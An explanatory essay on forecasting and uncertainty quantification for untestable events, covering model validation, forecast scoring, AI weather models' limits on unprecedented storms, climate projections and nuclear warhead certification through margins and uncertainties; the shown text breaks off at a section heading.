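# Predicting high-stakes events that cannot be tested: uncertainty quantification, forecasting and decisions under deep uncertainty

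## What a forecast needs, and what is missing when no test is possible

Some decisions depend on how something will behave, or whether an event will happen, when no one can test it beforehand. Engineers face this problem when they certify nuclear warheads during a moratorium on test explosions. Geologists face it when they estimate how much a waste repository will leak over 10,000 years, and governments face it when they weigh the chance of a nuclear war. One method for such cases is uncertainty quantification (UQ), in which analysts identify the sources of error in a model-based prediction and estimate how far off it could be. Forecasters assign probabilities to future events, with or without a model. When people cannot agree on the probabilities, analysts use decision-making under deep uncertainty to find choices that would have tolerable results in many different futures.

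Weather forecasters and warhead designers both rely on physics and large computers, but only the forecasters can check their predictions against outcomes every day. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain finds out within a day whether it rained, and after a year has 365 such comparisons. A designer who vouches for a warhead that nobody is allowed to detonate can go a whole career without learning whether the judgement was right.

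The rain forecast has other advantages too. It uses governing equations, the mathematical laws that determine how a system's state changes over time. For weather, these describe the motion of air and the exchange of heat and moisture. The forecast predicts observables, quantities such as temperature and rainfall that people can measure and compare with a model's output. Stations, balloons and satellites also measure its starting state afresh every day.

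The National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, illustrates the value of repeated outcomes in *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012). At Norman, Oklahoma, 90 percent of daily high temperatures fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service's forecast from the day before. Using each day's high as the forecast for the next day gives a margin of 14°F for the same share of days. Anyone can check both figures by comparing the forecasts with recorded temperatures, without relying on any meteorological theory.

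For rain, the observable is also the quantity of interest, meaning the quantity a decision depends on. Warhead designers can measure a great deal about the warhead's materials and components, but the quantity of interest is how the whole device performs in a nuclear explosion, which they cannot measure under a test ban.

### Well-posed problems

Equations do not always yield a usable answer. In lectures at Columbia University in 1911, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked what data one must supply with an equation for the problem to be "correctly set". Mathematicians now call such a problem "well-posed", meaning that a solution exists, is unique, and depends continuously on the data. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Well-posed problem* defines continuous dependence to mean that for any tolerance $\epsilon$ on the solution there is a $\delta$ such that two sets of data less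 than $\delta$ apart give solutions less than $\epsilon$ apart.

The continuity condition is needed in practice because every measurement contains some error. Hadamard (1915) argued in *Four Lectures on Mathematics* that a calculation whose results are "utterly changed by an infinitesimal error in starting" can have no meaning in applications.

Heat in a metal rod illustrates the point. Suppose the ends of the rod sit in ice and somebody measures the temperature along its length. The heat equation then determines the temperature at every later time, and small measurement errors fade away. In suitable units, an error shaped like a ripple with $n$ humps shrinks by a factor of $e^{-n^2t}$ after time $t$. If we run the equation backwards to find how warm the rod was earlier, the same error grows by a factor of $e^{n^2t}$ instead. With five humps and $t=1$, an error of a millionth of a degree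 becomes an error of about 72,000 degrees. This factor increases without limit as the number of humps rises, so no thermometer is accurate enough to recover the earlier temperatures reliably.

This sense of "well-posed" is narrower than the everyday one, which just means "clear". "Will anyone use a nuclear weapon in war before 2050?" is clear, and in 2050 people will know the answer, but there is no equation whose solution could exist or be unique. A problem can also meet Hadamard's conditions without allowing a useful forecast. Continuity means only that some starting accuracy would be good enough, and that accuracy may be unattainable. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, errors grow so quickly that a detailed forecast for a day several weeks away would need better measurements than any instrument can provide.

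### Checking a model: a ball and a tower

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes an international standard for the basic vocabulary of model-checking, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022). The National Research Council explains the ideas with a bowling ball. Someone wants to know how long the ball takes to fall 100 metres, but the only tower is 60 metres high. The schoolbook model gives the time to fall from height $h$ as $t=\sqrt{2h/g}$. For the example, the experimenters pretend to know only that $g$, the acceleration due to gravity, is between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. The model then predicts that the 100-metre drop takes between 4.1 and 5.0 seconds.

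Verification is checking that a computer code solves its equations correctly. Here that is trivial, because anyone can work out the formula by hand. A large simulation usually has no known exact solution, so its developers test the code on special problems whose answers they know. Passing many such tests cannot prove that the code is free of errors.

Calibrating a model means adjusting its parameters to fit data. The experimenters time drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, with a typical timing error of a tenth of a second, and keep the values of $g$ that fit. Those five timings narrow the range of predicted times for the 100-metre drop from 0.9 seconds wide to roughly 0.3.

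Calibration infers causes from effects. With many parameters and few measurements, quite different settings may fit equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model has the physics right.

Validation is checking, against measurements, that a model represents reality well enough for a stated use. The experimenters drop the ball from 60 metres, a height they did not use in calibration, and the measured time agrees with the prediction. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (Sornette, Davis and colleagues, 2007) repeats the engineer Patrick Roache's distinction between verification, which is solving the equations right, and validation, which is solving the right equations.

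Predicting the 100-metre drop is an extrapolation, meaning that the model is used under conditions outside those in which it was checked. The 0.3-second range covers timing error and the uncertainty about $g$, but not the possibility that the model omits something that starts to matter at greater heights and speeds. The obvious candidate is air resistance, which hardly slows a bowling ball but would slow a basketball a good deal.

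Adding air resistance to the model helps, up to a point. In a second version of the example, the experimenters time a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball, calibrate a friction coefficient along with $g$, and then predict the fall of a softball from 100 metres. The softball lies between the other three in size and density, which gives some confidence in the prediction, but its surface is different and nobody has dropped one. The National Research Council calls it an open question how much wider the error range should be as a result. The problem is harder for complex models, which have so many parameters that almost any new case lies outside the tested region in some respect.

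For this reason the Council rejects the bare statement that a model is "validated". The statement should also specify the quantity, the accuracy and the range of conditions. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues went further, arguing that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, because such systems are never closed and more than one model can account for the same results. Sornette and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reply that statisticians have long known that tests can reject a hypothesis but never prove it. In their view, trust in a model grows as it survives more tests, especially tests of a new kind. This seems right as a reply to Oreskes, but it makes trust depend on new tests, and a test ban rules those out for the full weapon.

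"Calibration" can mean adjusting parameters, but it also means how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If rain falls on about 70 percent of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70 percent chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Measuring this takes a long record of forecasts, so nobody can measure the calibration of a single probability given for a single war.

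### Chance, ignorance and disagreement

Suppose an expert says that a weapon has a 10 percent chance of failing. The National Research Council points out that this could mean two things. The factory may produce weapons of which one in ten, at random, is defective. This is aleatory uncertainty, the variation between repetitions or possible futures that more knowledge would not remove. The expert could also mean that there is a 10 percent chance that the science behind the design is wrong, in which case none of the weapons work. That uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge and evidence could reduce it.

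A single weapon has a 10 percent chance of failing in both cases. With two weapons, the chance that both fail is 1 percent if the risk comes from random duds. If the risk is that the science is wrong, the chance is 10 percent however large the stockpile. Spare weapons therefore protect against random duds but not against bad science. One successful test explosion would reveal little about the dud rate, but it would rule out the possibility that the science is so wrong that no weapon can work. A ban on testing therefore does the most harm when the uncertainty is epistemic, as it is about the science.

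In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) made a related distinction. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, as a fire insurer does with houses. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. Knight thought that people facing uncertainty still turn their opinions into odds and act on them much as they would on real odds, but they have no group of similar instances to check those odds against.

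Some risk analysts would still give a probability when no test is possible. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguish frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, which for them measures a state of knowledge. They define the probability scale with a lottery. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, "probability 0.632" is the confidence a person should have of drawing number 632 or lower, and a person can have the same confidence about an event that will happen only once. When data are short, they write, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." To combine the two ideas, Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recommends stating a probability for each possible frequency. This suits the doubtful weapon, for which one could state a 90 percent probability that hardly any fail and a 10 percent probability that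 all of them do.

The approach works best if people with the same evidence arrive at the same probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that ideal reasoners must do so, but real experts often do not. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) start from this disagreement in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND. They define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that relates the main driving forces, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. This definition is broader than Knight's category because two parties who care about different things, such as farms and fish, could be deeply uncertain even with excellent data and a common model.

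### Three questions about a risk

Kaplan and Garrick also gave risk analysis its standard form. They say that asking about a risk means asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it discards too much information. The formula gives a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same value as one certain death, though few people would treat the two alike.

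Calculation can help estimate the likelihood and consequences of a scenario, but it cannot by itself identify everything that can happen, because a simulation follows only the scenarios that somebody has thought to put into it. For example, a computer code can trace the effects of a broken pipe once an engineer has specified the break. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large 1970s American assessment of nuclear power accidents, argued that the analysts had listed a finite number of infinitely many possible scenarios, and that the danger lay in the ones they left out.

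Kaplan and Garrick concede the point and make two replies. The first is that every alternative to building reactors also has unlisted scenarios, so incompleteness cannot by itself count against reactors. That is fair when the alternatives are about equally familiar, but less convincing when one of them is new. The second is to add a category called "other" to the list and estimate its probability from evidence, including the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This at least turns a vague worry into a number that people can argue about. But a clean record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, there is about a 37 percent chance of a century without one.

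### Forecasting, bounding and choosing

Forecasting an outcome, bounding an error and choosing an action are separate tasks, but people who argue about predictions often confuse them. A forecast states what will happen, such as a 70 percent chance of rain, and the outcome eventually provides evidence for or against it. A bound states how far a prediction could be from the truth, and it can be useful even when the prediction is poor. For example, the crude range from before the first timed drop of the softball may be enough if we only need to know whether it takes more than 10 seconds to fall. Quantification of margins and uncertainties, the US weapons laboratories' framework, is a way of bounding errors. It covers whether a warhead would work if used, but not how likely anyone is to use it.

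Choosing an action also requires a list of options and a view of what matters. Two people who accept the same forecast of rain can disagree about whether to carry an umbrella. Lempert and colleagues propose asking which actions today would serve long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring, and a good answer need not include a prediction. People who confuse the tasks may mistake a tight error bound on one component for a forecast about the whole system, or use the lack of a forecast as an excuse for not deciding.

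The eight cases that follow run roughly from the most testable to the least. Weather comes first because forecasters have equations, measurements and daily outcomes that test their forecasts, so it shows what each of these contributes. Later cases lack some of them, and for nuclear war and advanced AI there is no agreed model and no record of the event itself to check against.

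## Weather: forecasting with known equations and daily checks

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation in Reading, England, runs a new global forecast several times a day. Its main model uses physics that scientists have known since the nineteenth century. The equation for the wind, for example, is Newton's second law for air on a rotating planet:

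$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p - 2\boldsymbol{\Omega}\times\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{F}$$

The left side is the acceleration of a parcel of air. The terms on the right are the push from high pressure towards low, the deflection due to the Earth's rotation, the pull of gravity, and friction. Other equations express the conservation of mass, energy and water.

No computer can solve these equations at every point in the atmosphere, so the model solves them approximately, in short time steps, on a grid with points about 9 km apart. A thundercloud can fit between two grid points, so modellers represent its average effect with approximate formulas called parametrisations. The model is less reliable than the equations because of these approximations, which are partly fitted to data.

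### Estimating today's weather

A forecast needs starting values at every grid point, including the many where nobody has taken measurements. Forecasters get these values by data assimilation, which combines an earlier forecast, usually a few hours old, with new measurements.

Take a single temperature. Suppose the prior forecast is 20°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer reads 23°C with a typical error of 1°C. (Much of that second error comes from using a reading at one spot to represent a 9 km square.) If the two errors are independent, the best weighted average gives the thermometer a weight of

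$$K=\frac{2^2}{2^2+1^2}=0.8$$

The new estimate is $20+0.8\times(23-20)=22.4$°C. Its typical error is $\sqrt{(1-0.8)\times 2^2}\approx 0.9$°C, which is smaller than the error of either source.

ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, does this for millions of variables at once. It searches for the starting state from which the model best fits both the prior forecast and all the observations made over several hours. The result depends on the forecasters' estimate of the size of the prior forecast's errors, which they have to tune. ECMWF cut this estimate by a uniform 16 percent when it upgraded the system in November 2024 (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*). In the example, that cut would lower the answer from 22.4°C to 22.2°C.

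The system can also reject good observations because they contradict the prior forecast. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* warns that this can do harm, as when the system discards buoy readings near a hurricane.

### Why small errors grow

Small errors in the atmosphere grow over time, unlike those in the metal rod, which faded. A slightly misplaced patch of warm air can change where a storm forms, and the storm then changes the winds around it. If errors doubled every two days, a starting error of 0.1°C would reach 3.2°C after ten days. Halving the starting error would delay that by only two days.

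The real limit is stricter, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow fastest. If the first halving of the error adds two days to the forecast, the next adds one, the next half a day, and so on, the total gain never exceeds four days, however good the instruments become. Forecasters have not reached this limit. *AI meets its match* (Sidik, 2023) describes work by Selz and Craig, who concluded that measurement errors are still large enough to matter more than this limit.

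Forecasters cannot remove the starting error, so they estimate its effects with an ensemble. ECMWF runs its model 51 times, once from the best estimate of the starting state and 50 times from slightly different states, with random changes to the parametrisations. If 30 of the 51 runs produce rain, the raw probability of rain is 59 percent.

*On the Statistical Formalism of Uncertainty Quantification* (Berger and Smith, 2019) describes how ensemble forecasts changed before a storm struck north-west Europe on 28 October 2013. Fifteen days ahead, models indicated that a major storm was plausible. Six days ahead, it appeared in many of the 51 runs, and three days ahead in virtually all of them.

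The spread of the runs predicts how wrong the forecast is likely to be, and forecasters can test that prediction. Over many days, the typical error of the ensemble's average should equal the typical spread. Haiden and colleagues found a very good match for the pressure pattern in the middle of the atmosphere, but the spread was too narrow for temperature about 1.5 km up.

### Scoring the forecasts

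Meteorologists call the comparison of forecasts with outcomes "verification", although engineers would call it validation. For yes-or-no events such as rain, a common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Here is a four-day example.

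| Day | Stated chance of rain | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80% | rain | 0.04 |
| Tuesday | 30% | dry | 0.09 |
| Wednesday | 60% | dry | 0.36 |
| Thursday | 10% | dry | 0.01 |

The average is 0.125. Someone who said 25 percent every day, which is how often it rained, would have scored 0.1875.

The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but announces $p$, the expected score is

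$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. Leaving out the squaring would spoil this. With plain differences, a forecaster who believed in a 70 percent chance would expect to score 0.42 by saying so and 0.30 by announcing 100 percent, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

A reliability diagram shows whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Analysts group a long record of forecasts by stated probability, then plot how often the event happened in each group against that probability. Suppose rain fell on 44 of the 200 days with a 20 percent forecast, and on 65 of the 100 days with an 80 percent forecast. The first point, at 22 percent, lies almost on the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. The second, at 65 percent, lies well below it because the forecaster overstated the chance of rain on those days.

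With 100 days in a group, chance typically moves the frequency of rain by about 4 percentage points, so a shortfall of 15 points is hard to explain by chance. With 10 days, chance moves it by about 13 points, and the same shortfall would be weak evidence of a fault. A long record also lets forecasters correct the fault by announcing 65 percent whenever the raw figure is 80. But calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated without helping people tell wet days from dry ones.

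ECMWF scores forecasts of quantities such as temperature with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up Brier scores over all possible thresholds. For temperature, the score is in degrees, and Haiden and colleagues count a forecast as a large error if its score exceeds 5 degrees. The share of ensemble forecasts with such errors fell from about 7 percent to 3 percent over 20 years. Three-day forecasts of a tropical cyclone's position are now off by just under 150 km on average, the lowest error so far.

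### Storms stronger than any in the data

In 2025 ECMWF began running an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), operationally alongside its physics-based model. AIFS contains no equations of motion. It learned how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made by data assimilation. It still takes its starting state from the physics-based system. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its medium-range forecasts, up to 15 days ahead, typically have errors 5 to 15 percent smaller than the physics-based model's. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but underestimates their strength.

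A model that relies on past data may fail when its inputs change. AIFS worked well at first, but then began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault its developers named "rain pox". One cause, according to ECMWF (2026), was that an upgrade to the physics-based system changed the soil-moisture values it supplied. Daily checks expose this sort of fault quickly, but help less with an event that has never happened.

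Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing data from an AI weather model's training set. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. The team trained 25 copies of the model, FourCastNet, five on each of five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They decided what to remove using central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class.

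| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, but no strong storms | About as good as Full |
| No strong storms | The quarter with tropical pressures below 988 hPa, roughly Categories 3 to 5 | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Such samples in the North Atlantic only | Worse than Full in the Atlantic, but many storms well below 970 hPa |
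| No strong Pacific storms | Such samples in the western Pacific only | Worse than Full in the Pacific, but many storms well below 970 hPa |

The random version is the control. It had as few samples as the version without strong storms, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failure.

Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h within a day in 2023, is the clearest example. The researchers ran each set of five models from 51 starting states, for 255 forecasts per set. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full or random data predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5, although about a day late. When the training data contained no strong storms, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first, and the predicted pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. In a later account of the study, Sun and colleagues put Lee's true minimum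 pressure at 960 hPa.

The usual scores would not have revealed the weakness, because the models trained without strong storms predicted the hurricanes' paths about as well as the others and scored about the same on everyday weather.

The training data included pressures this low in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help, probably because those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water. Strong tropical storms in another ocean did help. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, models trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as those trained on the full data. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about strong tropical storms in one ocean to another, but it could not generalize to tropical storms stronger than those in its training data.

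Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model, and they only conjecture that others share the weakness. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based models did better than AI models on record-breaking weather, which at first seemed to support the conjecture, but *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes that result largely to the scoring. Zhang and colleagues scored the forecasts only on occasions when an extreme occurred, which favours a model that predicts extremes often, since its false alarms do not count. When false alarms do more harm than misses, the AI models generally do better.

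In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in every region and at every lead time they examined. *Beyond the record* (2026) extends the finding to most of the variables tested, even beyond local records. Results were more mixed for the 178 tropical cyclones that Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. In 2025 the best AI model forecast storm locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could compare, but its peak winds were still too weak.

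These results are compatible with the 2025 experiment, because a heat record in one country may be ordinary in another, and FourCastNet could also learn from examples elsewhere. A storm stronger than any anywhere in the training data is a harder test. In principle, the physics-based model has an advantage there because its equations apply to record storms too, but its parametrisations are based on observed weather.

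Researchers can also simulate unprecedented storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly altered the starting state of Hurricane Fiona (2022) in a weather model until the storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Emergency planners could use such a simulation, but no measurements exist to check whether the storm's simulated strength is accurate.

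### Climate: much the same equations, but one outcome

Climate models share most of their equations with weather models and add parts of the Earth system that change slowly, such as ice sheets and the deep ocean. Climate projection is possible despite chaos because it predicts averages and ranges, not the weather on a given date. For example, forecasters can predict that next July in Europe will be warmer than January, even though they cannot forecast the weather on 14 July.

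The difficulty is checking forecasts against outcomes. Berger and Smith call a task "weather-like" if forecasters repeat it often and soon learn the outcomes. In a "climate-like" task, the decision is effectively made once, there is almost no record of past forecasts and outcomes, and the model will be obsolete before the outcome is known. Choosing a new aircraft design is also climate-like by this definition.

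They ask whether the standard statistical treatment of UQ works in both cases. It starts from two equations:

$$y_R(x)=y_M(x,u)+b(x,u), \qquad y_O(x)=y_R(x)+\varepsilon$$

Here $y_R$ is what happens in reality under conditions $x$, and $y_M$ is the model's output with parameters $u$. The term $b$ is the discrepancy, the part of reality that the model misses, and $y_O$ is a measurement with error $\varepsilon$. For the falling ball, $x$ is the height, $u$ is the strength of gravity, and $b$ is the effect of air resistance, which the model omits. Analysts give each unknown a prior probability distribution and update these distributions together using the data. If the model is slow, they replace it with an emulator, a fast statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of runs. If they leave out $b$, the parameter estimates shift to false values that compensate for the model's errors.

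In a study of car suspensions, engineers drove a test car seven times over a road with two potholes, ran a computer model 65 times, and estimated the discrepancy between the two. They then predicted the forces on a very different car without seeing its test data. The raw model was badly wrong about the largest jolt, but the corrected prediction was right. The correction failed on a smaller dip about two seconds later, because nothing like it had appeared in any earlier test or model run.

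There are no measurements of the climate of 2100 from which to estimate $b$. Modellers can estimate it from past data and assume that it will still hold, but the suspension study shows how that assumption can fail even in a simple system. Berger generally supports the method, while Smith doubts that it can give probabilities fit for decisions about the climate.

Thompson and Smith (2019) argue further, in *Escape from model-land*, that an ensemble deals with errors in the starting state only if the equations are right. "Model-land" is their name for a world in which researchers test models against other models. If the equations are slightly wrong, a chaotic model can produce a forecast that is far off even from a perfect start, which they call the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect. Running several models does not solve the problem, because they are not random draws from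 a set that includes the truth. For example, mountains in climate models can be kilometres lower than the real ones, and if every model has this error, they could all agree on the wrong mountain rainfall.

On the blog RealClimate, climate scientists reply that all models are wrong, which they call a truism. Observations have errors too, so they expect mismatches between models and observations, and they see investigating these as a classic way to learn something new. This is a good answer to anyone who would discard a model after one mismatch, but Thompson and Smith do not propose that. It also suits quantities that people can observe now, such as this decade's temperatures. It helps less with projections for 2100, because any mismatch will appear too late to correct today's decisions.

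Thompson and Smith see two ways out of model-land. One is repeated testing on new outcomes, which works for weather. The other is expert judgement about how far to trust the model. Their example is the 2013 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The central 90 percent of its climate models' results gave a range for global temperature in 2100. The IPCC's experts, some of whom had worked on those models, judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within that range.

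## Nuclear weapons: certifying performance without nuclear tests

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, after about 1,000 explosions, but has kept its warheads in service. Each year the directors of its three weapons laboratories tell the president whether the warheads would still work and whether a nuclear test is needed to be sure. Like climate modellers, the directors know many of the governing equations but get no new outcomes to check the final answer. They have one advantage over climate modellers, which is that their predecessors tested the designs now in the stockpile or close relatives of them.

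### What replaced the tests

Most modern warheads contain a nuclear explosive package, in which a first stage, the primary, releases energy that drives a second. The two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, are responsible for the package. Sandia is responsible for the components that arm and fire it, and can test many of them. But according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the processes in the package are so fast, extreme and closely linked that some parts of it can be tested only in a nuclear explosion.

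Nuclear tests gave weapon designers limited information. Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, draws on his years at Livermore, where he was responsible for more than a dozen tests and later became director. Experimenters could infer a weapon's yield, the total energy released, but seldom learned why it had that yield, because little information escapes from inside an exploding weapon. No design was tested often enough for statistical analysis, and few weapons were tested in the form in which the military would have used them. In Miller's account, certification was always a judgement by experts, who used tests as only part of their evidence.

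In 1993 the government set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to strengthen the rest of that evidence. Designers now use modern codes to recalculate old tests and compare the results with the archive. In the testing era, designers often had to adjust a code differently for each test, even within one family of designs. Today the same settings often fit a broad category of warheads, although Miller says no single approach yet reproduces the whole archive. Computers are about ten million times as powerful as they were 30 years ago, so the codes can include physics that designers once had to leave out.

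New data come from experiments without a nuclear explosion. Physicists take X-ray images of imploding components and use giant lasers to bring small samples to the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion. They also run "subcritical" experiments, which never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Inspectors examine weapons from the stockpile for defects and signs of ageing.

When Livermore's designers simulated past tests in the 1960s, the results seemed to violate the conservation of energy. The programme succeeded in explaining the discrepancy only after testing had ended, through better theory, simulations and experiments, which shows that understanding can improve without nuclear tests. The episode also shows that a successful test proves little about a code, because for decades the laboratories built weapons that worked while their codes could not account for all the energy.

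The last element is peer review. In 2009 a committee of the US National Academies' National Research Council reviewed the laboratories' methods at the request of Congress. One chapter of its review, *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, describes the yearly process. The team responsible for a warhead presents its analysis, and a "red team" that includes people from the other laboratories and from outside looks for faults. A separate panel, whose members include retired weapon designers, advises the military commander in charge of nuclear forces. The president receives the conclusions of both, with a statement on whether a nuclear test is necessary. The committee thought outsiders could examine the laboratories' approach but not redo the analysis, because nearly everyone with the expertise belongs to the weapons community.

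### Gates and cliffs

In 2001 Los Alamos and Livermore began to develop quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) as a common way to present all this evidence. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) use the example of a petrol engine to explain it in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a study for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government.

They start with the usual way of handling errors. If a result $R$ depends on an input $x$, and $x$ could be off by $\delta x$, then $R$ could be off by about

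$$\delta R = \left|\frac{dR}{dx}\right|\,\delta x$$

To combine the errors from several independent inputs, analysts square them, add the squares and take the square root. The formula treats $R$ as linear over the range of the error, which is reasonable if $R$ changes smoothly.

In the engine, $x$ is the energy of the spark and $R$ is the energy from the burning fuel. Suppose that a spark of at least 10 units ignites the fuel and releases 100 units of energy, and a weaker spark releases none. The normal spark is 16 units. The slope there is zero, so the formula gives an output error of zero. But if the spark could be off by 8 units, it could be as weak as 8 units and fail to ignite the fuel. The formula also fails close to 10 units, because the slope there is enormous and the outcome also depends on factors such as temperature and fuel mixture.

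JASON calls the sudden drop a "cliff" and the ignition a "gate". Once the fuel has caught fire, the strength of the spark hardly matters, so analysts only need to know whether the spark was strong enough. They can therefore measure the margin, $M$, which is how far the spark's strength is from the cliff, instead of how much the output varies. They then compare $M$ with its uncertainty, $U$.

For a warhead, experts draw up a "watch list" of the critical steps in the explosion and estimate $M$ and $U$ for each. The best-known requirement is that the primary's yield be high enough to drive the second stage. JASON found that $M/U$ was between 2 and 10 for most of the failure modes the laboratories had studied. The laboratories changed the design of one component whose ratio was unsatisfactory. Los Alamos later used QMU to justify two changes that added margin to another warhead, and to close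 a nine-year investigation.

Analysts who use gates assume, for simplicity, that a step that barely succeeds sets up the next step as well as one that succeeds easily. JASON warned that this may be false for some weapons, in which case analysts must simulate the explosion from end to end.

### What a ratio hides

Suppose the threshold is 10, the normal value is 16 and the uncertainty $U$ is 2. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the main chapter of the 2009 review, defines the margin $M$ as the gap between the best estimates of the threshold and the normal value, so $M=16-10=6$ and the ratio $M/U$ is 3. JASON also subtracts the uncertainty, so $M=16-2-10=4$ and the ratio is 2.

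The difference matters for rules of thumb. JASON says that a ratio above 2 gives more than 99.8 percent assurance if $U$ is the standard deviation of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. This is correct for JASON's definition of margin, which puts the threshold three standard deviations away when the ratio is 2. Under the other definition, the threshold is only two standard deviations away, and the chance of failure is about 17 times as high.

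The laboratories also differed over $U$. In the 2007 assessment, Livermore used one standard deviation and Los Alamos used two, so a ratio of 3 by Livermore's method would be 1.5 by Los Alamos's. Methods also differ in how they combine the uncertainty about the device with the uncertainty about the threshold. The 2009 committee's formula adds them. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013), a guide for new staff at Livermore, takes the square root of the sum of their squares. In its example, a margin of 5 and two uncertainties of 1 give a ratio of 3.5, whereas simple addition would give 2.5. The guide treats ratios above 3 as high confidence, so the device in this example qualifies under Raboin's formula but not under the committee's.

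Even with agreed definitions, the ratio does not determine the chance of failure. For the device with a threshold of 10 and a normal value of 16, that chance depends on what the 2 stands for.

| Meaning of $U=2$ | Chance of falling below the threshold |
|---|---|
| The largest possible error | 0 |
| The standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution | 0.13% |
| The scale of a Cauchy distribution | 10% |

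The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but its long tails make extreme values much more common. With a margin of $3U$, it gives a failure chance of $\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan 3\approx 0.10$. Reducing that chance to 0.13 percent would require a margin of about $240U$. In everyday terms, JASON says, a long tail is the chance that something is "broken". The laboratories have too few data on nuclear components to show which curve is right, so they rely on simulations and judgement.

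The meaning of the ratio also depends on the kind of uncertainty. In the Sandia report *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties*, Diegert, Klenke and colleagues (2007) note that a ratio of 1 implies a reliability of 84 percent if $U$ describes Gaussian variation between devices. If $U$ is instead a firm limit on what scientists do not know, any ratio above 1 means the device will work. The design laboratories mostly have the second kind of uncertainty. They report no measured reliability for the nuclear package to the Defense Department. According to Raboin, they assert that it is 1.0 because they never had enough tests to measure it, even before the moratorium.

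In *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2006), Pilch, Trucano and Helton, also from Sandia, object that a list of ratios hides such details from decision makers. They want decision makers to see the best estimate, each kind of uncertainty and the judgements behind them, and to treat QMU as one input among several.

Finally, a ratio covers only a failure mode that somebody has listed. The 2009 committee warned that a change that increases one margin could trigger a different failure, and that a narrow application of QMU might hide this. JASON saw appeals to "unknown unknowns" as a way of blocking everything short of new tests. It argued that designers already understood nearly everything about these weapons, at least qualitatively. This argument is more persuasive for old designs than for new ones, and JASON worried that some of this knowledge would disappear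 as designers retired.

### One dud in ten, or ten in ten

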